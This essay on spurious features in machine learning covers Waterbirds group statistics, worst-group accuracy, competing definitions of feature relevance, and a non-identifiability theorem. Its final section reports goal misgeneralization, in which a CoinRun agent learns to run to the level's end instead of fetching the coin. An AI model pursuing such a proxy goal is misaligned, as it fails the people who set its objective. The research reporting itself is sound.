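# Whether spurious features can be identified without the true labeling function: group labels, human annotation and their costs

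## What makes a feature spurious?

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on why that answer is right. The standard setting is an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories. In ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs, most pictures labeled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most labeled "tench" (a freshwater fish) show a fisherman holding the fish. A classifier can do well on such data by responding to flowers and fishermen, but it will then fail on a butterfly sitting on a brick wall. In a more worrying case, networks trained to recognize pneumonia relied on metal tokens that hospitals leave in their chest X-rays.

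*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects these cases from earlier work and defines spurious correlations as patterns that predict the target in the training data but are "irrelevant to the true labeling function". *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias as other names for the same problem. Some researchers call it Clever Hans behavior, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.

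### The parts of the definition

The input x is whatever the classifier receives, such as the grid of pixel values in a photograph. The label y is the input's category. A feature is any property of the input, such as a flower in the frame, the color of the sky, or the shape of a bill. The training examples come from the training distribution, which has its own imbalances. Calling a feature predictive in training is a claim about frequencies in that distribution, for example that the label "butterfly" is more common among pictures with flowers than among all pictures.

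The true labeling function is the rule that gives every possible input, including inputs nobody has collected, the label the task's designer intends. On the simplest reading, a feature is irrelevant to this rule if changing only that feature never changes the label. For example, placing a butterfly against a brick wall changes the background but not the label. The features the rule depends on are called core features.

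Anyone with the training data can check whether a feature predicts the label by counting how often the two occur together. It is harder to check whether the feature is irrelevant to the true label, and some researchers leave that condition out. *UNMASK* (2026) counts any attribute that shifts the probability of a label in training as spurious. Read literally, that definition makes wings a spurious feature for the label "butterfly".

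In an artificial problem every part of the definition is in plain view, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves. The inputs in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) are strings of +1s and −1s, and the label is

$$y = -x_1 x_2,$$

which comes to +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they agree. The third entry does not occur in the formula. The data source nevertheless produces strings in which x₃ equals the label most of the time, with exceptions in a share λ of cases, where λ is below one half. So x₃ is predictive and irrelevant, and a reader can confirm both by looking. A predictor that simply outputs x₃ is right on every string that follows the pattern and wrong on every exception. According to the title, stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, gives this shortcut priority.

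### Waterbirds

Photographs do not come with a formula for their labels, so researchers who want a controlled test have to build it themselves. The best-known example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made from two existing collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. CUB contains photographs of birds, each with a species name and a pixel-by-pixel outline of the bird, and Places contains photographs of scenes.

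The dataset's builders labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes, mergansers and a few others) "waterbird", and every other species "landbird". They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new background. Water backgrounds came from the ocean and natural lake categories of the Places dataset, and land backgrounds came from its bamboo forest and broadleaf forest categories. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the remaining 5% of each the opposite background. The task is to name the type of bird, and, leaving aside any errors in the species labels, the background is irrelevant to that task because the builders designed the dataset that way.

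They also know the background of every picture because they put it there. The recorded background is the spurious attribute. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, it has its own column next to the label and the species. The first rows are black-footed albatrosses, nearly all pictured over water and a couple in a forest.

A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, and the annotation that assigns an example to its group is a group label. Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups:

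| Group | Training images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The two groups that are rare in training and lack the usual link between background and label are the minority groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the same division.

Some papers assign these counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water. A table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the error, which turns a dataset of mostly landbirds into one of mostly waterbirds. Both versions satisfy the 95% rule, so it can't be used to tell which is correct. But Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, state that the smallest group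 is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. If those are 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds in all, and 1,057 is the only count that fits the rest.

Waterbirds is still popular despite the mix-up, even well outside the image-recognition literature. For instance, *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), a statistics paper, uses it as the real-data example.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

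Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the classifier f with the smallest average loss over the N training examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss ℓ is small when the prediction fits the label and large when it doesn't. Every example has equal weight, so a group's influence on the result depends on its size. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute 56 of the 4,795 terms in the sum. The formula doesn't include groups, so ERM needs no group labels.

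Average accuracy can also hide a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a hypothetical test set has 1,000 pictures: 475 landbirds on land, 475 waterbirds on water, 25 landbirds on water and 25 waterbirds on land. A classifier that gets 470 right in each of the large groups, 15 of the landbirds on water and 10 of the waterbirds on land has an average accuracy of 96.5%. Its accuracy is 98.9% in each large group, but 60% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. The lowest of these, 40%, is its worst-group accuracy, the standard score on benchmarks for spurious features. A classifier that used only the background would still average 95% on this test set, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

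Real networks come close to that extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM. After one pass through the data, its average test accuracy was 93.8%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. After 300 passes, the average rose to 97.3% and the worst group to 60.0%. The network then classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned to classify new exceptions reliably.

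The slides for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) give the test error for each group: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. These errors provide a second check on the group sizes. Weighted by the counts in the table above, they average 2.7%, which agrees with the 3% on the slides. The swapped counts would give 5.5%.

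The weighting also lowers the reported average error. In the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the rare combinations are numerous enough to measure. When Sagawa and colleagues report an average, they weight each group by its share of the skewed training set, so the average reflects performance when birds mostly appear on their usual backgrounds. Without this weighting, the same network's average error would be between 10.7% (the figure for landbirds) and 22.5% (the figure for waterbirds).

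Worst-group accuracy also varies widely between experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% for ERM on Waterbirds, and *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) reports 76.8%. The original paper reported 60.0%, although all three started from the same type of pretrained network. When Kirichenko and colleagues varied routine training settings, such as the learning rate and the random cropping of images, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but average accuracy hardly showed the difference, staying between 94.4% and 98.1%.

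Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two datasets besides the pasted birds. The first was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair color as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. ERM's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. The second was MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are common in the contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. ERM's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group.

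For all three datasets, the researchers had to choose the attribute before they could form any groups, and they say they used prior knowledge of the spurious correlation to choose it. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures failure only across groups formed using that attribute, and a network could score well on it while relying on some other irrelevant property that nobody recorded.

### A function known only by its examples

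The species list behind Waterbirds gives only part of the labeling function. It maps species to labels, but a classifier receives pixels, and nobody has written down a rule that maps pixels to species. Sagawa and colleagues had a species name for each photograph in CUB, so the training procedure receives 4,795 labels rather than a rule for producing them. This is normal in machine learning. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes the training data available to the learner as a finite sequence of labeled examples.

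The misleading correlation is in the same examples. Bird type and background point to the same label in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. Only the 240 minority images distinguish a rule based on the bird from one based on the background, and a rule that uses the background except in those 240 images also fits every training label. A network with a perfect training score and a 40% error rate on new images of waterbirds on land may have learned a rule like this.

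Without the 240 images in which bird and background disagree, the rules "name the bird" and "name the background" produce the same label for every picture in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind and tested them on both tasks. A network scored on bird type reached 38.4% accuracy in its worst group, and one with the same training settings scored on background reached 36.1%. The labeled training images are the same for both tasks, but the spurious feature is the background in the first and the bird in the second.

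## What fixes which features are relevant to a task?

If the same labeled images can be used for naming either birds or backgrounds, which of the two is relevant depends on something other than the data. Researchers have proposed several criteria for relevance, which conflict even in simple cases.

### Changing one feature at a time

Stated exactly, the simplest criterion is that feature i is relevant if some pair of inputs x and x′ differs in that feature alone and has different labels under the true labeling function f:

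$$x_j = x'_j \ \text{ for all } j \neq i, \quad \text{but} \quad f(x) \neq f(x').$$

One such pair is enough. In the formula y = −x₁x₂, for example, flipping x₁ always flips the label, so x₁ is relevant.

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, give an example where the answer depends on which inputs are possible. There are five features, each 0 or 1, but X₄ is always the opposite of X₂ and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. That leaves eight possible inputs, all equally likely. The label is

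$$Y = X_1 \oplus X_2,$$

where ⊕ yields 1 if its two sides differ and 0 if they agree. Since X₄ is the opposite of X₂, the formula Y = X₁ ⊕ (1 − X₄) produces the same eight labels.

No two of the eight inputs differ only in X₂, because X₄ changes with it. By the criterion above, neither X₂ nor X₄ is relevant, even though working out the label requires one of them. Adding the other 24 combinations of values doesn't help until somebody decides their labels. X₂ is relevant and X₄ isn't if the first formula is the intended rule, and the reverse holds if the second is. The same problem arises with the bird and the background in a dataset where the two always correspond.

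### Relevance as a matter of probability

John and colleagues applied four definitions from the earlier literature to this example:

| A feature is relevant if ... | Relevant features |
|---|---|
| it appears in every logical formula for the label | X₁ |
| its value changes the probability of some label | none |
| its value changes the joint probability of the label and the other features | all five |
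| its value changes the probability of some label when all the other features are already known | X₁ |

None of the four separates X₂ and X₄, which are useful but interchangeable, from X₃ and X₅, which are useless. John and colleagues therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. Let Sᵢ stand for all the features except Xᵢ. A feature is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur,

$$p(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i, S_i=s_i) \neq p(Y=y \mid S_i=s_i).$$

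Under the last definition in the table, a feature is strongly relevant if removing it loses information about the label. A feature is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but the inequality in that definition holds with some subset of the other features in place of Sᵢ. In the example, X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant.

These definitions depend on a probability distribution, not on anyone's intentions, so they can count spurious features as relevant. In another artificial problem from the same paper, a logical formula determines the label from four features, and an extra feature matches the label 75% of the time. The extra feature adds nothing once the other four are known, but it helps predict the label on its own, so it is weakly relevant. Standard decision-tree programs put it at the root and produced less accurate trees than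 they would have without it. When John and colleagues let a search procedure discard features according to their effect on estimated accuracy, the error fell from 18.8% to zero.

A patient's social security number is a more extreme case. No two patients share one, so in a set of medical records the number determines the diagnosis. An algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient set of features would pick only the number, which can't predict a new patient's diagnosis.

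The second definition in the table has had an odd career. John and colleagues trace it to a 1989 paper on relevance, and it is also the condition for a spurious correlation in *UNMASK*:

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y).$$

### Causes and effects

Statisticians worked on this problem long before machine learning took it up. Simon (1954), in *Spurious Correlation*, called a correlation genuine if the two variables are causally related in a wider system of variables and equations. He argued that nobody can test this without adding variables and assumptions to the original two. Suppes, in *Problems of causal analysis in the social sciences*, gives the working version from applied statistics: a correlation between X and Y is spurious if it vanishes when one holds a third variable Z constant, or

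$$P(Y \mid X, Z) = P(Y \mid Z).$$

A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense and still be stable and useful. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the moon. Bright nights and large tides are correlated because both depend on the moon's phase. Among nights with the same phase the correlation disappears, and lighting up the beach wouldn't change the tide. But somebody without a lunar calendar could still predict the tides from the brightness of the night.

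Holding Z constant isn't a complete test, because the correlation between X and Y vanishes both when Z causes X and Y and when X causes Y only through Z. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether X causes Z or Z causes X, which has to be learned from something other than the correlation.

Machine learning papers still commonly describe spurious features in causal terms. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes them as predictive of the label on average but not causally related to it. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which is about detecting concepts inside neural networks, describes them slightly differently, as predictive of the concept but not causally necessary for it.

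Counting only direct causes of the label as relevant creates a difficulty when the label itself causes the features. Pneumonia causes cloudy patches on a chest X-ray, and removing them from the image would not change whether the patient has pneumonia. Under this definition, the patches are just as spurious as the metal token in the corner.

One solution is to redefine the label. If it records a radiologist's verdict on the image rather than the state of the patient's lungs, then the patches do cause it, because the radiologist sees them. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) describes the same choice for text. The text is an effect of the label when a reviewer forms an opinion before writing, as may happen, but it is a cause when an annotator reads the text and then picks the label. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause.

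The alternative is to change the label and see which features change. Giving a patient pneumonia would alter the lungs on the X-ray but not the token. Eisenstein mentions this version for cases where labels cause the text, and it seems to give the right answer here, provided that the illness doesn't affect how the hospital takes the picture. Suppose that staff scan the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves its own mark on the image. The illness then causes the mark, and a researcher who still wants to exclude it needs another reason to do so.

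The choice of direction also matters in practice because, according to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), a method that handles spurious correlations under one causal structure may not perform well under another.

### Necessary and sufficient words

Classifying each feature as either relevant or spurious hides an important difference between features in language. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares the word "Titanic" in a film review with the word "not". A classifier might associate either word with a label. But the film's title has no effect on whether the review is positive (famous films may attract good reviews), whereas "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

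They measure the difference with two probabilities, which they borrow from the theory of causality. Let xᵢ be the word in question, x₋ᵢ the rest of the text, and Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) the label that the text would have if somebody set the word to xᵢ. The probability of necessity is

$$\mathrm{PN}(x_i, y \mid x_{-i}) = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \,\big|\, X_i = x_i,\ X_{-i} = x_{-i},\ Y = y\big).$$

To work it out, start with a text that contains the word and has label y. Replace the word with a random one that fits the context, and find the probability that the label changes. The probability of sufficiency is

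$$\mathrm{PS}(x_i, y \mid x_{-i}) = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \,\big|\, X_i \neq x_i,\ X_{-i} = x_{-i},\ Y \neq y\big).$$

Here one starts with a text that lacks the word and has a label other than y, inserts the word, and finds the probability that the label becomes y. Averaging over contexts gives one value of each kind for each pair of word and label.

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both about zero for "Titanic". For "not" in sentence-pair inference, necessity is high and sufficiency is low. In one of the paper's examples, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". If "not" were replaced with a blank, nobody could tell what the label should be. Yet adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence usually doesn't make it contradict its partner.

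A feature that has little effect on average can still matter in some cases. A film's title, for example, matters when a reviewer writes that another film was "on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency, and call the feature spurious if the result is above zero. They acknowledge that this definition, strictly applied, probably makes every feature in language spurious, since context can modify the effect of any word. In practice, they suggest treating features with high sufficiency as non-spurious.

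I think the more useful part of their scheme is the necessity score, because it predicts what happens when somebody removes the feature.

Joshi and colleagues tested this with a language model on two features of sentence pairs. The first was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added so that it appeared with the label "neutral" 90% of the time. The second was the share of words the two sentences have in common, which is often necessary for the label. They then erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing the exclamation marks did little harm to accuracy, but erasing word overlap reduced it sharply.

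Neither probability can be computed from the training data, because both depend on the labels of altered texts that aren't in it. Joshi and colleagues say that domain knowledge is often enough to judge whether the values are high or low. Where it isn't, a language model can generate the altered texts, but a person still has to label them, and those judgments take the place of the true labeling function.

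### Are all single-word correlations spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a criterion that needs no altered texts. They argue that in a language understanding task no single feature should carry information about the label by itself. With two labels this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \ \text{ for every feature } x_i.$$

Any departure from this is spurious, including the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews. The word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't rely on it alone.

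They attribute such departures to bias in how people collect data, and model the bias as rejection. A person draws an example from an unbiased source. If the example contains the word xᵢ and has label 0, the person throws it away with probability rᵢ and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with label 1 then becomes

$$p_b(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}.$$

With no rejection this is one half. With a rejection rate of 10% it is about 52.6%, which is hard to notice in a small dataset. The standard test statistic for a proportion,

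$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}},$$

would be around 0.5 if the word occurred 100 times and around 5.3 if it occurred 10,000 times. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

Gardner and colleagues ran a version of this test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three labels and a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. Many words failed it, including "for", "to" and "there". They also gave a trained network single words with no other text. The network's average probability for the label "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) was 14.7 percentage points higher for words with strong statistical links to that label than for words with weak ones.

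The test is easy to run and requires no labeling function, but it rests on a very strong assumption. Gardner and colleagues themselves make an exception for the grammar task of deciding whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it. After "have", a phrase with "of" nearly always belongs with the noun. They don't count this as an artifact, because the rules of English almost determine the answer. They also concede that using the word "amazing" is sensible if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, and misleading only if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

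Eisenstein's reply starts with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise, and Gardner and colleagues' criterion doesn't distinguish between the two correlations. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does.

He builds a small grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect the label without correlating with it. In the first case, 40% of sentences praise pizza, 40% criticize sushi, 10% criticize pizza and 10% praise sushi (the percentages are one setting of a parameter in his model). The word "pizza" then appears with praise 80% of the time, although swapping the foods never changes the sentiment. In the second case, half of the positive sentences have the form "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while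 the negative ones are split equally between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". No single word predicts the label, but changing either the verb or the adjective reverses it. This is the same structure as y = −x₁x₂, where each of the two core features can be useless by itself.

So correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense. Gardner and colleagues' test produces a list of candidates, and somebody who knows the task has to judge which of them are spurious. Eisenstein also points out a limit of his own approach. In his grammar, "wasn't" and "delicious" both influence the label, and neither criterion gives a reason to treat them differently, even though researchers have long wanted to single out negation as suspicious in sentence-pair inference.

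### What researchers appeal to in practice

Few researchers use any of these definitions. Bell and Wang searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They screened a random 200, kept 49, and added 16 that those papers often cited. They both read these 65 closely and agreed on a set of categories. With a research assistant, they then applied the categories to the other 513 papers. This yielded 222 more, for a total of 287.

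| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability: it doesn't hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance: it has no bearing on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness: using it is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness: a person wouldn't use it | 53 | 18% |
| Causality: it isn't causal | 12 | 4% |

A paper can count under several headings, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The counts show that the textbook meaning of "spurious" is rare in this literature. They record how researchers justify their concern, often in an introduction, and they aren't evidence about which criterion is best.

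*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes generalizability, the most common reason, by splitting each input into a core part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and a spurious part, whose distribution given the label changes. Anyone with both datasets can check this, but the answer depends on the test set. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which future data they have in mind. If a correlation had to hold in all conceivable data, every correlation would be spurious.

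Human-likeness also doesn't fully settle which features are relevant, since people differ in how they see, and in medicine the aim is often to do better than a person. Harmfulness can conflict with the other reasons for calling a feature spurious. Bell and Wang note that online abuse does target minorities, so mentions of a minority group are a stable sign of abuse. A filter that uses this sign will still penalize people for innocent mentions of the group.

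### Four cases

Applying the criteria to four well-known cases gives these verdicts:

| Criterion | Fisherman, for "tench" | Negation, for "contradiction" | Hospital token, for pneumonia | Gender, for blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any link with the label is spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Changing it alone can change the label | Spurious | Relevant | Spurious | Spurious |
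| It directly causes the label | Spurious | Relevant | Spurious | Spurious |
| Changing the label changes it | Arguably relevant | Relevant | Spurious | Spurious |
| Necessity / sufficiency | Low / low | High / low | Low / low | Low / low |
| The link holds on new data | Not underwater | Less so with other writers | Not at other hospitals | Probably, among celebrities |
| A person would use it | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
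| Using it is harmful | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

The first row is the same throughout, and it would be the same for the fish, the lungs and the hair.

Negation causes the widest disagreement, partly because people may be judging either the word "not" or a rule based on it. The word is relevant because it changes what a sentence means. The rule "if there is a 'not', answer 'contradiction'" is wrong, and it works in training partly because of the crowd workers' writing habits. Researchers who call negation spurious usually mean the rule, so removing the word from the network's input would be the wrong remedy.

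Whether the fisherman is relevant depends on the test. If people mostly photograph tench after catching them, the species of fish affects whether there's a man in the picture, so he is relevant under the reversed causal test. He also gives some help to a person who can't identify the fish, since he suggests a species that anglers catch. But the picture still shows a tench if he is painted out, so the test that changes one feature at a time excludes him.

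Nearly every consideration supports the same verdict on the token. According to Bell and Wang, the network had learned from scans at three American hospitals, where technicians put the token in slightly different positions. The position identifies the hospital, and pneumonia is more common among patients at some of the hospitals than at others. Using the position this way would still work on new scans from the same three hospitals, so an ordinary test set wouldn't expose it.

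The reasons for objecting to the use of gender to predict hair color are weaker than CelebA's popularity as a benchmark suggests. About 95% of the blond people in CelebA are women, and the same imbalance may well hold in other celebrity photographs. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* lists gender among the non-causal features. But if famous women bleach their hair more often than famous men do, gender is an indirect cause of hair color, acting through the hair itself. Bell and Wang think the correlation counts as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, and they doubt that it does much harm by reinforcing stereotypes. The clearest objection is functional, because a man with blond hair is blond and a classifier that relies on gender may label him otherwise.

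### The designer's intent and the facts

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" and seldom a property of the data. Their best evidence is the photograph of a man with a tench. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so the man is irrelevant because the only label available for the photograph is the name of his fish. He would presumably see it as a picture of himself with his catch. If ImageNet labeled the photograph "angler", the man would be the core feature and the fish would be merely correlated with the label.

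The obvious reply is that the designer's intent selects the task but doesn't determine which features are relevant to it. Once the task in Waterbirds was to label birds by species, the background was irrelevant, whatever the dataset's designers believed. A designer can also be wrong about whether a feature is relevant, which would be impossible if relevance were only a matter of opinion. For example, someone who wants a pneumonia detector and dismisses a faint shadow as noise has made a medical mistake if the shadow is a sign of the disease.

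This reply is right about the functional criterion. Given a function f and a set of possible inputs, either some pair of inputs differs only in the feature and has different labels, or no pair does. The reply also explains why Gardner and colleagues can call "amazing" both useful and a red herring, because they are describing two tasks. It works less well for generalizability, which depends on where somebody will use the classifier, and for harm, which is a reason to forbid a feature whether or not it's relevant.

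The weak point is the phrase "once the task is fixed", because a designer fixes a task with a category name and some examples, which leave many inputs undecided. For example, it isn't clear whether a drawing of a tench counts as a tench, or whether a man with bleached tips counts as having blond hair. Such inputs may have no intended label until the designer chooses one, and until then it is also unsettled whether a feature that matters only for those inputs is relevant or spurious.

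Most disputed features aren't like that. Everyone agrees that the tench would still be a tench without the fisherman. They know this because they know what a tench is. They couldn't have learned it from the training set, which doesn't contain the same photograph with the man removed.

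## Can the training data alone separate spurious features from relevant ones?

A learner that has only images and labels lacks the knowledge people use to dismiss the fisherman as irrelevant. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, in general, no amount of such data is enough to determine which features are spurious. They give an example small enough to check by hand.

In this setting, the data come from several environments, meaning sources or conditions of collection, such as different hospitals. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label can change. The learner receives the examples pooled together, with no record of which environment each came from.

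### Two processes that produce the same data

The example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y, each 0 or 1. Half of the data comes from each of two environments.

In process A, X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label copies X₁ 75% of the time and takes the other value otherwise. X₂ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. X₁ is the invariant feature and X₂ is spurious.

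Process B starts from X₂, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label copies X₂ 85% of the time. X₁ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Now X₂ is the invariant feature and X₁ is spurious.

Pooling the two environments averages out the part that changes. Under process A, X₂ matches the label (80% + 90%)/2 = 85% of the time, and under process B, X₁ matches it (80% + 70%)/2 = 75% of the time. So in both cases X₁ has a match rate of 75% and X₂ has one of 85%. Once the label is known, whether one feature matches it has no bearing on whether the other does, so the probabilities multiply:

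| Features that match the label | Process A | Process B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| X₁ only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| X₂ only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Both labels are equally common under either process, so these four numbers describe the pooled data completely. No statistical test on the pooled data can tell the processes apart, even with unlimited examples. But someone who knew which environment each example came from could tell them apart by comparing X₁'s match rate across the two environments. The rate is 75% in both under process A, but 80% in one and 70% in the other under process B.

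### Theorem 1 and its proof

Lin and colleagues' general result, their Theorem 1, assumes that the data come from a process of the form

$$Y = g(X_v, \varepsilon), \qquad X = q(X_v, X_s).$$

X_v stands for the invariant features, defined as the direct causes of the label, and X_s for the spurious ones. The noise ε is independent of X_v. The function q combines the features into the learner's input, as a bird and a background combine into a photograph, and must lose no information. The theorem also requires P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0, so that the spurious features and the label occur together.

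Under these assumptions, for every such process there is another that generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different invariant features. At least one feature that is spurious in the first process is invariant in the second.

The proof works by reversing the order of events. Any joint distribution of the features and the label can be split up as

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\; P(Y \mid X_s)\; P(X_v \mid Y, X_s),$$

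and this formula doubles as a recipe for making the data. The rival process draws the spurious feature first, then a label with the frequencies that go with that feature, and finally the feature that used to be invariant. A random number between 0 and 1 supplies the noise. For example, if 85% of the inputs with X₂ = 1 have the label 1, the process outputs 1 whenever the random number falls in an interval of length 0.85. In the example above, this turns process A into process B. When there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious ones.

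The theorem puts no limit on how strange the rival may be. It also concerns causal roles, because Lin and colleagues define invariant features as direct causes, though they note that the literature has no single definition. How useful a feature is for prediction is a separate question, which the data can sometimes answer.

### A test on colored digits

Lin and colleagues also tried the two processes on images. CMNIST, an existing dataset of handwritten digits in red or green, follows process A, with the digit's shape as X₁ and its color as X₂. The researchers built a counterpart, MCOLOR, that follows process B, so color is the invariant feature and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

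They compared ordinary training (ERM) with three other methods. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is given the true environments and searches for a predictor that is optimal in all of them. EIIL infers the environments instead. LfF ("learning from failure") gives more weight to examples that a first network misclassifies.

| Method | True environments supplied? | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
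|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Each method that isn't given the environments fails on one of the datasets. EIIL does about as well on CMNIST as a method that is given the true environments, so it would look like a solution if CMNIST were the only test.

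The failures follow almost exactly from the identical training distributions. A method that sees only inputs and labels should learn the same classifier from both datasets, apart from chance. Suppose this classifier gives the obvious answer when shape and color agree, and follows shape in a share q of the images where they disagree. On the CMNIST test set, both features match the label in 7.5% of images, shape alone in 67.5% and color alone in 2.5%, so the expected accuracy is

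$$0.075 + 0.675\,q + 0.025\,(1-q) = 0.10 + 0.65\,q.$$

The same calculation for MCOLOR gives 0.85 − 0.75q. EIIL's 67.2% on CMNIST implies that q is 0.88, which predicts 19% on MCOLOR, and the actual result was 17.8%. The prediction for ERM is 80% and the result was 80.1%. For LfF, the prediction is 72% and the result was 74.2%. The calculation doesn't apply to IRM because the environments it receives differ between the two datasets.

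No value of q raises both accuracies above about 45%, so a classifier of this kind does worse than coin flipping on at least one of the two tests.

### Exceptions and noise

What the data can reveal about a feature's usefulness depends on whether they include exceptions (examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree) and on whether the core feature always agrees with the recorded label. Papers on spurious features often run together three cases that differ in these respects:

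| Case | Core feature matches the label | Spurious feature matches the label | Best possible accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect correlation | 100% | 100% | 100%, with either feature | CoinRun |
| Clean labels with exceptions | 100% | 95% | 100%, with the core feature | Waterbirds |
| Noisy labels | 75% | 85% | 85%, with the spurious feature | CMNIST |

### Perfect correlation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards rather than labels. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" always earned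 the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels of this kind got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may just come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

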